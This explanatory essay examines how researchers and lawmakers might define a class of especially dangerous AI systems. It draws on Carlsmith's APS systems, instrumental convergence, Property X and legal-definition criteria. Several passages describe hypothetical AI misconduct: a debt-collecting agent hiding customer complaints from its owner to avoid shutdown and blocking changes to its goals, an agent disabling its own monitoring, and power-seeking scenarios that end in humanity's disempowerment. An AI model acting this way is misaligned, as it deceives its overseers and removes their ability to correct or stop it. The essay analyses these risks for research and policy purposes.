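# Defining a class of AI systems with special dangers

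## Why define a special class of AI systems, and what must the definition do?

Most software called artificial intelligence (AI) carries ordinary risks, such as a spam filter hiding a real message or a translation program getting a word wrong. Since before chatbots became common, some researchers have argued that systems that plan, act on their own and understand their situation could be dangerous whoever runs them. Lawmakers want rules that cover the most dangerous systems without covering systems like spam filters. Both groups need a way to specify which systems they mean. Some proposed tests are based on planning or on strategic awareness, which is an understanding of what gaining or keeping power would bring about. Others are based on human-level ability, particular skills such as helping to make biological weapons, or the amount of computing that developers used for training.

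### From text generator to agent

A large language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to produce text in reply to text. When used only in this way, it is a text generator. For example, an employee at a small firm whose customers pay late can paste the list of debts into a chat window and ask for a polite reminder. The model returns a letter, and the employee reads it and decides whether to send it.

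The firm can also connect the same model to its accounts and mailbox and have it collect the debts. The program then looks up who owes what, sends letters, processes the replies and tries another approach when a letter has no effect. If it mistakes a paid bill for an unpaid one, the customer finds out before the firm does. This second arrangement is an AI agent, a system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, treats the repeated cycle of planning, acting and observing the result as the mark of an agent. The study uses "planning" for any output that would count as planning if a person had produced it, without claiming that the system has a mind.

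The model may be identical in both arrangements. The difference is the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. A model on its own keeps nothing from one call to the next, as *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) explains, so it cannot carry a task forward without a scaffold. According to *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026), an agent's model determines during the task which actions to take, how many and in what order, and two runs of the same task may differ. As a result, nobody can inspect the full list of actions beforehand.

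This makes it harder to say what a definition should apply to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat window, web access and other parts. If the special class consists of agents, a customer who adds a scaffold to a model months after its release may create a member of the class without changing the model.

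### Where the danger lies

Writers on AI risk used to sort harms into two kinds: misuse, where a person uses a system to do harm, for instance by faking a video to disrupt an election, and accidents, where a system behaves in a way that nobody intended. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) argued that this leaves out structural harm, where the technology works as designed and nobody abuses it, but it changes people's incentives for the worse. Its historical example is the European railway network before the First World War. The network's interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and on one prominent but disputed account this helped cause the war.

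Real cases can involve more than one of these kinds of risk. When an Uber self-driving car killed a person in early 2018, commentators first blamed its vision software. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that a jumpy vehicle would look bad beside its competitors, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive. Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the case to show that an apparent accident can have structural causes. People also disagree about how to classify carelessness. In a comment on the essay *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one reader argued that negligent but unintended disasters fall between accident and misuse. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that calling a product failure an accident excuses nobody, since people call the Boeing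 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing.

Misuse, accident and structure describe how harm comes about. To describe where the danger lies, *AI Systems of Concern* (Matteucci, Avin and colleagues, 2023) draws on a definition of risk with three components. Hazard is whatever in the system could do damage. Exposure is the setting in which people deploy the system and how far the damage could spread. Vulnerability is how badly prepared people are to avoid or limit the damage. For the firm with the late payers, the hazard is an agent that can send threatening letters by mistake, exposure grows with the number of customers it can write to, and vulnerability is high if nobody checks the letters before they go out.

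Matteucci and colleagues ask whether something in certain AI systems makes them more dangerous than others, regardless of the operator and the context. They think so, and they call the suspected cluster of traits "Property X". The claim behind a special class has to be that, across most realistic users and settings, systems with these traits are more dangerous than equally useful systems without them. It can't be that they do harm in every setting, since an agent sealed inside a test machine harms nobody. The class also doesn't rank systems by the total harm they do. Matteucci and colleagues deliberately leave out systems that lack the traits, even where a bad setting would make them hazardous. A crude text generator used by a fraud ring, for example, would fall outside the class but might do more damage this year than any system in it.

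How hazardous a system is depends on its capability, meaning what it can do, and its propensity, meaning what it tends to do when it has the chance. Capability is enough for misuse. A model that can explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen is a hazard even if it never raises the subject, because the malicious intent comes from the user. By contrast, an agent that disables its own monitoring to finish a task needs both the skill to do so and a tendency to use it. Testers measure capability by giving the system good tools and getting it to perform as well as it can. They measure propensity by watching what it does when nobody has asked for the behaviour, and the result can change with the situation they have set up. A definition based on propensity is therefore much harder to apply, although it is closer to what people fear from autonomous systems.

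### A scientific job and a legal job

In research, the definition specifies which systems a theory of danger covers. If someone argues that planning systems will tend to resist being switched off, critics need to know which systems would count as counterexamples. The definition may refer to facts that nobody can yet observe, such as the goals a model acquired in training, and researchers can easily revise it later.

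A legal definition determines who has which duties. A company has to know whether the rules apply before it builds or sells a product, and it may have good reason to design around them. The definition also has to be one that a regulator can apply using evidence it can obtain. In the United States, the exact words of a statute now matter more than they used to. *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Adams, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), a handbook for legislators, points out that the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision weakened agencies' power to interpret and update the terms Congress uses.

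The duties must also fall on the right party. European Union law places separate obligations on providers of AI models and on providers and deployers of AI systems. But Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic records and more than 80 policy and standards documents and found no clear and consistent distinction between the two terms. They describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of a companion app, AlienChat, of producing obscene material. The court attributed the fault to the app rather than the underlying model, because components the developers had added brought out the behaviour. The problem is more acute for agents. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) reports that agentic AI had no clear legal definition at the end of 2025, and that Singapore's framework offers only a working definition.

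A single definition may not be able both to capture what an AI system is and to be practical for regulators to apply. Sun and colleagues wrote a separate pair of definitions of models and systems for each purpose. Proposals for the special class tend to be semi-technical, stating part of the test in measurable terms and leaving part to judgement. One example is "an agent that completes day-long programming tasks unaided, and whose model of the world is good enough to represent the effects of gaining power". An engineer can measure whether an agent completes the tasks, but somebody has to decide what "good enough" means.

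Matteucci and colleagues concede that their cluster of traits has no agreed definition and that nobody can yet measure it directly. They argue that policymakers should go ahead anyway, because experts would mostly agree when rating particular systems and because trying out rules will show which indicators work. This is a reasonable argument for funding evaluations or asking companies to report. It is a much weaker argument for penalties, because a company can hardly be at fault for misjudging how a panel of experts would have rated its product.

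### What makes a legal definition good

In *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, the lawyer Jonas Schuett (2019) derived six requirements for legal definitions from European and American law and from good legislative practice. A definition must not be over-inclusive, because that would violate the European principle of proportionality, or under-inclusive, because the law would then fail to achieve its purpose. It must be precise and understandable, because people must be able to know their obligations. It should also be practicable, to reduce the courts' work, and flexible, so that the legislature does not have to amend it constantly. Schuett then assessed existing definitions of "AI", and definitions that name a particular capability, against these requirements.

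| Requirement | What it demands | Definitions of "AI" | Definitions by capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not over-inclusive | Leaves out cases that need no regulation | Fail | Fail |
| Not under-inclusive | Takes in every case that needs it | Fail | Fail |
| Precise | Gives a clear answer in a particular case | Fail | Pass |
| Understandable | Non-experts can apply it, at least in principle | Debatable | Pass |
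| Practicable | Little effort and ordinary information suffice | Debatable | Pass |
| Flexible | Lasts through technical progress | Pass | Pass |

Schuett concluded that lawmakers should base a law's scope on the risk they want to reduce, rather than on the word "AI". They should define that scope by combining a technical approach, a use and a capability. Capability alone is too broad a criterion, because an industrial robot and a vending machine can both move physical objects. Schuett considered the objection that courts deal with vague words all the time, but replied that some words are vaguer than others, that "AI" is especially vague, and that leaving the definition to judges only changes who has to solve the problem.

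The favorable assessment of capabilities as a basis for definition does not carry over easily to the special class, because Schuett's examples are mostly yes-or-no questions, such as whether a machine can handle objects or make a decision without a human, while planning and strategic awareness come in degrees. Schuett also considered artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI roughly as able as people across most cognitive tasks, and doubted that any definition of its generality could meet the requirements. Schuett suggested that lawmakers instead name narrower abilities that might lead to AGI, such as a system's ability to improve itself repeatedly.

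*Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey by the law professor Paul Weitzel, shows how badly definitions can go wrong in practice. It covers one hundred laws, strategies and agreements from 62 jurisdictions and international bodies. Thirty-two of them do not define AI at all. A quarter of the jurisdictions use definitions that, on Weitzel's reading, would cover a sundial, because it is an "engineered" device built on principles of astronomy. A judge would surely refuse to apply an AI law to a sundial, but the same looseness affects cases where the answer is less obvious. More than half of the documents mention autonomy or decision-making, usually with a phrase such as "varying levels of autonomy". Weitzel argues that even a program that shows a picture of a dog has some autonomy, because it sets some two million pixels without instructions from the user for each one.

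Weitzel's example of the opposite error is a 2019 definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. It defined an AI system as one that works towards "human-defined objectives", and several governments copied the phrase. Read literally, this excludes a system that has begun to pursue some other goal, so a law that used it would stop covering an AI just when people lost control of it. The OECD has since changed the wording to "explicit or implicit objectives". Weitzel thinks this fails too, because an implicit objective is one that the stated objective implies. That reading is narrow, since "implicit" could also cover goals that a system picked up in training without anyone stating them.

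Since no definition will fit exactly, Weitzel advises lawmakers to choose whether to make it too broad or too narrow. They should define autonomous weapons too broadly, because a missed case could be catastrophic, but define telemarketing too narrowly and accept some unwanted calls. Much of the disagreement over a special class of AI is about whether it is more like autonomous weapons or telemarketing.

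A definition that fits well at first can also stop fitting. Matthijs Maas gives two examples in the Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* (2023). In the 1990s, American export controls defined a "high-performance computer" as one that could perform 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary machines caught up so quickly that officials had to change the figure six times within a decade. The Outer Space Treaty of the 1960s banned placing nuclear weapons "in orbit", and the Soviet Union developed a weapon that would travel through space without technically entering orbit. In both cases the drafters used a proxy, something easy to identify that stands in for what they cared about, and the proxy stopped matching it. Laws that define dangerous AI by the amount of computing used in training run the same risk.

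### Four families of terms

Maas's main purpose was to map the vocabulary. The review covers 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI and sorts them into four families by what they focus on. The first describes the form of the system and includes AGI, "strong AI" and superintelligence (AI far beyond people in most cognitive tasks). The second describes how developers might build advanced AI, such as by enlarging present models or imitating the brain. The third concerns only effects on society. For example, "transformative AI" usually means AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did, regardless of how it works. The fourth covers critical capabilities that could enable extreme harm in particular domains.

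Most candidates for a special class belong to the first family or the last, or borrow from both. Terms for the form of a system are familiar, and they let the public debate what the leading companies say they are trying to build. Maas also lists their drawbacks for a regulator: people use them inconsistently, tests for them are disputed, and a system can be dangerous well before it is general. "Real AGI" may also always seem close but not yet here, in which case a law written for it would never apply. Terms for critical capabilities avoid this problem, but they cover only the dangerous abilities that someone has anticipated.

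## Which traits are said to make an AI system dangerous in itself?

The main argument for a special class starts from the observation that some things are useful whatever a person is trying to do. Someone saving for a boat and someone founding a charity both benefit from money, good health and freedom from interference. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012 applied this idea to AI. They argued that agents with very different goals would all find it useful to gain resources and avoid shutdown, a claim researchers call instrumental convergence. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, repeats Bostrom's list of five such sub-goals. An agent would tend to keep itself running, protect its present goals from change, improve its own reasoning, develop technology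 and acquire resources.

### An agent with a harmless goal

Suppose the owner of the firm with late-paying customers installs a far more capable agent and tells it to recover as much of the overdue money as it can by the end of December. The agent compares possible plans and picks the one it predicts will bring in the most.

Renting more computers would let the agent check more accounts and write better letters, so adding this step raises a plan's score. Access to the customers' bank records would raise it further. If the owner switched the agent off in June, it would recover nothing from July to December, so any step that makes a shutdown less likely, such as hiding a customer's complaint from the owner, raises the expected total. An instruction to go easy on poor customers would also reduce the total, so a plan that prevents the owner from changing the goal scores higher too.

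The agent could try to acquire computers and stay switched on without being asked to and without fearing shutdown. Most of this reasoning would also apply if its task were cataloguing beetles. The reasoning fails if the agent's goal also gives enough weight to what its owner would want, if its way of planning never leads it to consider such steps, or if it lacks the skill to carry them out.

Carlsmith describes a small-scale experiment in which training produced resource-gathering that nobody had directly rewarded. OpenAI trained two teams of programs to play hide and seek in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. It rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them. The hiders nonetheless learned to move blocks and lock them in place as barricades, and later to take the ramps before the seekers could use them to get in. The experiment is weaker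 evidence about systems whose developers try to prevent such behaviour, because, as Carlsmith points out, nobody was discouraging it here.

A system with a faulty goal can also do harm without seeking power. Carlsmith imagines an AI that runs an electricity grid and, in certain storms, supplies town A but not town B. People in town B may suffer badly, but the system does not try to take over more computers or stop engineers from replacing it. Carlsmith thinks people can usually notice and correct a fault like that. A capable system that was seeking power would work against the people trying to correct it, unlike nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not resist the cleanup.

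### Carlsmith's definition of an APS system

Carlsmith defines the systems of concern as those with advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness, which he calls APS systems. He chooses these properties because an incentive to gain power only affects a system that can recognise it and act on it.

Advanced capability means that the system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that confer significant power in today's world when done very well. Carlsmith's examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy. The system may consist of many smaller ones, but together they must automate the task almost completely. The system doesn't have to match people at everything, so the requirement is weaker than AGI. Carlsmith deliberately set the threshold low, accepting that it would include some systems that pose little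 threat. He doubts that any capability threshold is both necessary and sufficient for danger.

Agentic planning means making and carrying out plans, in pursuit of objectives, based on models of the world. Carlsmith's example is a person planning a trip from New York to San Francisco and then taking it. To avoid arguments about whether a machine, or even a human being, "really" plans, Carlsmith counts a system as a planner if what it does is close enough to planning that any difference would not affect predictions of its behaviour. For example, someone playing against a strong chess program should expect it to defend its king, whatever goes on inside it.

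A system can meet this standard without containing an explicit formula for its goal, maximising anything, or keeping the same goals in all circumstances. Its goals may be short-term, and observers may be unable to tell that it is planning. Even a system that can only answer questions may qualify if it plans its answers in pursuit of an objective. But a language model does not qualify merely because it writes a business plan on request.

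By this standard, AlphaGo, the program from the company DeepMind that beat a world champion at the board game Go, is a planner. So is MuZero, which learns a model of a game and uses it to choose moves. Thermostats and forest fires are not planners, although both tend to produce a particular result. Carlsmith was unsure about AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft with long and flexible strategies, because it may not represent the long-term consequences of its moves. Carlsmith was also unsure about models like GPT-3, a text generator released in 2020, because their output alone could not show how they worked inside.

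A system has strategic awareness if the models it uses in planning are broad and accurate enough to represent the effects of gaining or keeping power over people and the real world. A rough test is whether the system could predict, about as well as a human, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off. It must also use this knowledge in its plans. AlphaGo lacks strategic awareness because it models only the game of Go. A language model that can write a good essay on how coups succeed would also lack it if it didn't use that knowledge in plans of its own.

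One drawback of the "close enough" standard is that it puts part of the conclusion into the definition. Carlsmith acknowledges trying to define planning and awareness so as to support the prediction that a system will seek power by default if power would serve its problematic objective and it is in a position to recognise this. Carlsmith still treats the link between these traits and power-seeking as empirical, since a strategically aware grid controller might favour town A and never consider plans that involve gaining power. But the more of the prediction the definition contains, the more the argument depends on whether the systems people build belong to the class. The standard is also awkward for a legal definition, because a company would have to know how its system will behave before it could tell whether the rules apply.

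### From APS systems to catastrophe

Carlsmith's argument has six steps, all concerning the period up to 2070, and ends in an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps are true, so the running totals below multiply the probabilities to give the chance that all the steps so far are true.

| Step | Probability | Running total | A reason it might fail |
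|---|---|---|---|
| Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | AI progress may be slower than expected |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | Specialised systems may do the same work |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% | Training may remove most such behaviour, and tests may reveal the rest |
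| Some systems in use seek power and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | Smaller incidents may prompt people to act |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% | People may contain and correct the failures |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5% | The systems might create a good future |

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate from about 5% to more than 10%. These are personal judgements, and Carlsmith treats them as unstable. Low and high values for the same six steps gave results from about 1% to about 40%. Some critics of such calculations say that a long chain of steps makes the answer artificially low, because people hesitate to give any step a very high probability. Carlsmith also tried a version with only three steps and again got about 5%, but had already settled on the longer version, which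 may have influenced the result.

Once a system is in the class, the first two steps can be treated as certain, and Carlsmith's original estimates for the other four multiply to about 10%. Most of the remaining doubt is in the third and fifth steps. The fifth depends largely on how societies respond. The third concerns the systems themselves, and Carlsmith gives two reasons why developers may struggle to control their objectives.

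Developers may give an AI a goal they did not intend, for two reasons. The first is that they often reward a proxy for what they want. When developers rewarded an AI for hitting green blocks along the course of a boat race, it learned to drive in circles and hit the same blocks repeatedly. The second is that a system can learn the wrong goal even if the reward is exactly right. Suppose developers train a system to reach the exit of a maze, and a green arrow marks the exit in every training maze. The system may learn to look for green arrows instead, and nobody will notice until it meets a maze where the arrow is somewhere else. Neither example involves seeking power, so the further claim that a system with an unintended goal would seek power depends on instrumental convergence.

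### Four marks of agency

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, approach the subject from research on fairness and accountability, which has mostly studied harms that existing software does to particular groups of people. They decline to say which systems are agents and which are not. Instead they name four characteristics that increase a system's agency, especially in combination:

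- Underspecification is the degree to which the system can reach a goal without anyone telling it how.
- Directness of impact is the degree to which its actions affect the world without a human in between.
- Goal-directedness is the degree to which it acts as if designed or trained to achieve a particular measurable objective.
- Long-term planning is the degree to which it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions that reach far ahead.

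Their example is a review of the academic literature. A person using a search engine types in the queries, chooses what to read and writes up the results. WebGPT, an early OpenAI system that could browse the web, could do some of this work itself when given the topic. It was therefore more agentic than the search engine, although both served the same purpose.

Both lists exclude many factory robots. Such a robot may run for months without an operator, but Chan and colleagues say it lacks agency because it works within the factory and affects only the product it is making. A robot that repeats the same weld also has no model of power, so it is not an APS system.

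The definitions differ on the programs that choose what people see on social media. By 2023 YouTube, Meta and Spotify were using recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for the results of its actions. Such a program can score high on all four traits. Nobody tells it which video to show next or approves each choice, and it pursues a measurable target, such as the time people spend watching, over a long period. Chan and colleagues cite research showing that it can have an incentive to change users' preferences to raise its score. But it could do all this without understanding what gaining power would bring about, and Carlsmith's definition would then exclude it.

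The disagreement is reversed for a brilliant AI military strategist that can only answer questions. It could be an APS system if it planned its answers in pursuit of an objective and understood power well enough. But it would score low on directness of impact, because a general would have to act on its advice.

The lists differ because their authors are concerned about different harms. Carlsmith is concerned with systems that work against human control. Chan and colleagues also include harms that build up from many small decisions, and cite evidence that a single rent-setting algorithm may have contributed significantly to higher housing costs across the United States. An algorithm could cause that harm without resisting correction. Chan and colleagues also insist that calling a system an agent does not move moral responsibility from people to the machine.

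The four marks come in degrees, so they can rank systems but do not by themselves define a class. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a catalogue of agentic systems, covers systems that show a combination of the marks "to some significant degree". This loose description is good enough for a catalogue, but a law would need to specify how much of each mark is significant.

### Does an incentive lead to action?

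Bostrom's 2012 statement of instrumental convergence moves from what would help an agent to what the agent is likely to do. The philosopher David Thorstad objects to that move in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). Even if power would help agents with many different goals, it does not follow that they will pursue it, still less that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad has plenty of uses for money but would not rob a bank even if he were sure of getting away with it, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. The debt-collecting agent might likewise have several goals, and refuse to deceive the owner for the sake of a few more payments.

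Carlsmith had already considered a related objection, that many people show little interest in power, and replied that this depends on their circumstances. Most people have no reason to devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, because the chance of success is low, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. This is a good answer to the claim that humans lack the incentive, but it does not fully answer Thorstad's point, because crossing the street harms nobody and the question is whether AI systems would accept terrible harm to others to gain power.

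Much therefore depends on how badly an AI system's goals might go wrong. Thorstad notes that a system whose goals give slightly too much weight to people drinking green tea is strictly speaking misaligned but does not threaten humanity. In Thorstad's view, the known examples of faulty goals fall far short of the misalignment that the catastrophe argument requires, and many come from very simple systems. One such system, trained to open chests with keys, went on collecting keys and ignored the chests. Language models understand human wishes far better. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave moral reasons.

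The test shows that the model could recognise a monstrous plan when someone described it. But Carlsmith had expected capable systems to understand the right objectives, and argued that the main difficulty is getting them to pursue those objectives for their own sake. A chat answer is weak evidence of what an agent would do in the middle of a long research project. To find out, researchers would have to measure propensity by observing what such agents do when they have the opportunity.

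Formal work has narrowed the disagreement a little. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow argued that if an agent's basic desires were picked at random, convergence would bias its choices in certain directions but guarantee nothing. *The Veto Variable* (2026) replies that one part of the thesis does not depend on how goals are distributed. If a system must keep operating for some time to achieve its goal, an early shutdown makes it less likely to succeed. The paper concedes that this gives only the direction of the incentive, not its strength, which is also needed to predict what the system will do.

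Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for many goals, but thinks it may predict little, because one cannot always say which of an agent's options would give it more power without knowing its goals. The idea predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. Advanced capability lets a system do more damage, and on Tarsney's analysis it also makes the argument from convergence more reliable, which is a further reason to keep it in the definition.

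### Strict maximisers and looser goals

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, objects that "goal-directed" covers two different kinds of behaviour. A utility maximiser always takes the action it expects to score highest on one consistent measure of how good outcomes are, so it has a reason to take more resources whenever they would improve the score even slightly. A system that merely tends to bring about a result has no such reason to take every opportunity to improve its outcome.

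No real machine can be a perfect maximiser, because the calculations would be impossibly long, so Grace describes a range. An ordinary thermostat is at the low end, followed by one that also controls the windows. A system far along the range keeps the room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit by upgrading the house, paying for research and building a mining empire. Humans may not be very far along, but Grace still finds them close enough to maximisers to be alarming.

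A household robot near the thermostat's end of the range could run on a huge number of fixed responses, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway. It might tidy the house reliably without ever looking for a new way to do so. Similarly, an AI could make plans and forecasts to increase a supermarket chain's profits, as a manager would, without trying to control everything that affects those profits. If systems like these can do most of the work people want done, a class based on goal-directedness would contain many systems to which the argument for catastrophe does not apply.

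Grace also doubts that markets or training will push systems steadily towards strict maximising. Employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways, and customers may feel the same about AI. Some theorists expect a system with inconsistent preferences to correct them over time, because consistent preferences would serve it better by its own standards. Grace replies that a correction can leave the preferences inconsistent. Suppose a system prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. If it decides to value oranges and pears equally, its preferences are still circular. Time also matters. A player who cares only about winning the current timed chess game has no reason to spend the afternoon raising money for better training.

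Carlsmith's version of the argument requires only that a system resemble a planner closely enough for the usual predictions to hold, not that it strictly maximise. This wording avoids Grace's objection, but most of the problem remains. If a system plans well on familiar tasks and falls back on habit elsewhere, the predictions may hold only some of the time, and someone would have to show that they hold when the system could seize power.

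Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, call a system goal-directed if it fairly reliably brings about some objective, whatever happens inside it. In their view, the danger depends on how difficult the objective is. A car that drives itself across town need not be dangerous in the relevant sense. But a system that reliably achieves an objective beyond all of humanity at present must find new ways of doing so, and they expect most of these ways to involve steps such as acquiring resources or manipulating people. They also expect competition to make objectives harder. If one party uses AI to win an election, its opponents need a system that can win against that AI. Their argument also covers a system that only gives advice, because they treat the adviser and the people who carry out its plans as a single goal-directed system.

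This reply works well against the example of the household robot, whose fixed responses would not help it do something unprecedented. Its claim about what most new solutions contain is weaker. AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol partly with a move that baffled observers, but it neither gathered resources nor manipulated anyone, because the rules of Go allow neither. The claim is more plausible for tasks in the open world, where money and influence are available and other people may stand in the way. Jenner and Treutlein admit that they rely on intuition rather than exact argument to judge how difficult an objective must be before it becomes dangerous. If they are right, the difficulty and openness of a task may be a better guide to danger than whether the system is a strict maximiser.

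### How much of the danger comes from deployment

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, October 2026), an analysis of how AI could cause a catastrophe, puts even more weight on a system's surroundings. It describes autonomous systems along five dimensions: capability, autonomy, access, persistence and strategic competence. Autonomy is how far the system selects and carries out actions without human approval. Access covers the tools, permissions and people through which it can affect the world. Persistence is how long its activity continues, and strategic competence is the ability to anticipate how others will respond and to adapt when they resist.

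The table shows roughly how these dimensions match the two earlier lists.

| Trait | Carlsmith | Chan and colleagues | Sienicki and Sienicki |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill at important tasks | Advanced capability | Not a mark | Capability |
| Planning towards a goal | Agentic planning | Goal-directedness, long-term planning | Partly strategic competence |
| Understanding of power | Strategic awareness | Not a mark | Partly strategic competence |
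| Acting without detailed instructions or approval | Not required | Underspecification, directness of impact | Autonomy |
| Means of affecting the world | Not required | Directness of impact | Access |
| Continuing over a long time | Not required | Not a separate mark | Persistence |

Sienicki and Sienicki state that the five dimensions are not a checklist. A system with little autonomy can help a malicious user, and a single brief action can have lasting effects without persistence or clever planning. They write an autonomous system's potential to cause serious effects as a function of the five dimensions, Π = g(C, A, X, P, S), where X stands for access and the other letters are initials. They deliberately leave g unspecified, with no weights or scales and no assumption that more of any one factor always means more danger. The formula therefore lists things to investigate, but nobody could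 use it to calculate which systems belong to a special class.

Autonomy, access and persistence depend heavily on how people set a system up. Two copies of the same model can therefore pose different risks, and Sienicki and Sienicki say that testers should often assess the whole setup, including the model, its memory, tools, passwords and surroundings. If the debt-collecting agent can read the firm's accounts but not change them, it cannot alter a bill directly, though it can still mislead the owner about what they contain. Safeguards such as monitoring and the ability to step in also affect whether a dangerous action succeeds.

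Matteucci and colleagues want Property X to hold no matter who runs the system, but an operator can change three of the five dimensions without altering the model. This is a difficulty for the idea of a system that is dangerous in itself. Skill at planning and knowledge of how power works are better candidates for traits that a model carries from one setting to another. They also limit how far anyone can rely on the setting for safety, since the behaviour Carlsmith fears includes breaking out of a test environment, hacking into other computers and gaining access that nobody granted.

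## How could a regulator find systems with those traits?

An inspector visiting an AI company cannot see whether a system plans or has strategic awareness, because both depend on how the system works internally. Three proposals from 2023 to 2025 try to work around this problem. One has specialists test the few systems that look most capable, another bans companies from building certain planners, and the third limits how many actions an agent may take before a person checks its work.

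### Capability plotted against Property X

Matteucci and colleagues, who named the suspected cluster of dangerous traits Property X, place AI systems on a chart. The vertical axis is capability, meaning how competent and how general a system is, and the horizontal axis is Property X. The dangerous region is the corner where both are high. They argue that anyone who builds a system there must first have solved the alignment problem, the problem of making a system pursue what people actually want. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins better than any scientist would be high on the chart but far from that corner. A feeble video-game character that plots against the player would also be far from the corner, because it would be near the bottom of the chart.

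They also fear that systems could drift towards the corner. A system that seeks power will try to increase its own capability. A more capable system probably has a better model of the world, which may include a better understanding of power.

Matteucci and colleagues compare this with electricity, where generating capacity corresponds to capability and carbon emissions correspond to Property X. People can limit climate damage by using less energy, switching to cleaner sources or capturing the carbon, and the paper recommends doing all three. The AI counterparts are capping capability, capping Property X and continuing alignment research. Governments could give alignment researchers more time by slowing the growth of capability or by steering projects towards designs low in Property X, and the paper concentrates on steering.

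The comparison is imperfect because nobody has an instrument that can measure Property X the way an engineer can measure emissions at a chimney. Climate damage also depends on the total emissions from all power stations, whereas a single system on the chart can be dangerous by itself, and a country could not offset that danger by building many harmless systems.

Steering also has drawbacks, and Matteucci and colleagues think the restrictions would hurt most where people want great autonomy and long-term planning, as in military operations and autonomous scientific research. They expect systems low in Property X to be good enough for work such as drug discovery and disease diagnosis.

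### Seven ratings

To show what they mean by Property X, they rated seven systems themselves.

| System | What it does | Rating | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Predicts protein structures | None/low | No agency or long-term planning; narrow use |
| Facial recognition | Identifies people in images | None/low | No agency or strategic planning; might model emotions |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Drives a car | None/low | Short-term planning in a narrow domain; might model other road users |
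| A simulated, evolving worm | Lives in an artificial environment | Low | Plans, but with very limited strategic awareness |
| ChatGPT | Answers prompts | Low/medium | No agency or strategic planning; might model its users |
| CICERO | Plays Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation | Medium | Agency and strategic planning in a restricted domain |
| Gato | Plays video games, captions images, stacks blocks with a robot arm | High | Planning and strategic awareness within each of many domains |

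Gato's rating is the hardest to accept, because a system like this could hardly threaten anyone. Reed, Żołna and colleagues built it at DeepMind and describe it in *A Generalist Agent* (2022). They kept it to about 1.2 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, so that it could control a robot in real time. For the simulated tasks, they recorded specialist programs at work and trained Gato to predict each next action. They usually showed it a demonstration before it attempted a task. On a scale where random play scores 0% and an expert program 100%, Gato scored above 50% on 450 of 604 tasks. It equalled or beat the average human at 23 Atari games.

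Gato's weakness does not contradict the chart, which puts weak systems outside the dangerous corner however much Property X they have. The reasons for its Property X rating are a bigger problem, because they differ from those for CICERO mainly in that Gato works in many domains. Matteucci and colleagues count such generality as part of capability, so their two axes overlap.

Matteucci and colleagues' phrase "strategic awareness within each domain" is also looser than Carlsmith's definition for APS systems, which requires an understanding of power over people and the real world. Gato's scores at Atari games and block stacking are not evidence of that understanding. Elsewhere in the paper, they write that AI systems have so far shown the traits of Property X only to a very limited extent, which is hard to reconcile with a rating of "high".

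### Would experts agree?

Matteucci and colleagues did not test their prediction that experts' ratings would mostly agree, though their case for acting on a vague cluster partly depends on it. The table contains only their own joint assessments. Later work on related concepts gives some idea of what a test might find.

For *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025), three researchers read the code of ten applications built with AutoGen, a toolkit for making agents, and scored each application's autonomy. Their overall agreement was 0.64 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The paper calls this substantial, but agreement was only 0.47 on how easily people can observe the agents and 0.30 on the attribute called "action".

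*AgentStripes* (2026) presents a scheme for grading the maturity of AI agents and tests how much the grades depend on the judges and on the evidence they read. When only the panel of judges changed, the grade stayed the same in all eight repeats. When the dossier of evidence changed too, the grade stayed the same in only 11 of 22. The samples are small and the scheme grades maturity rather than danger, but the results suggest that experts can score the same dossier consistently while the outcome still depends on who compiled it.

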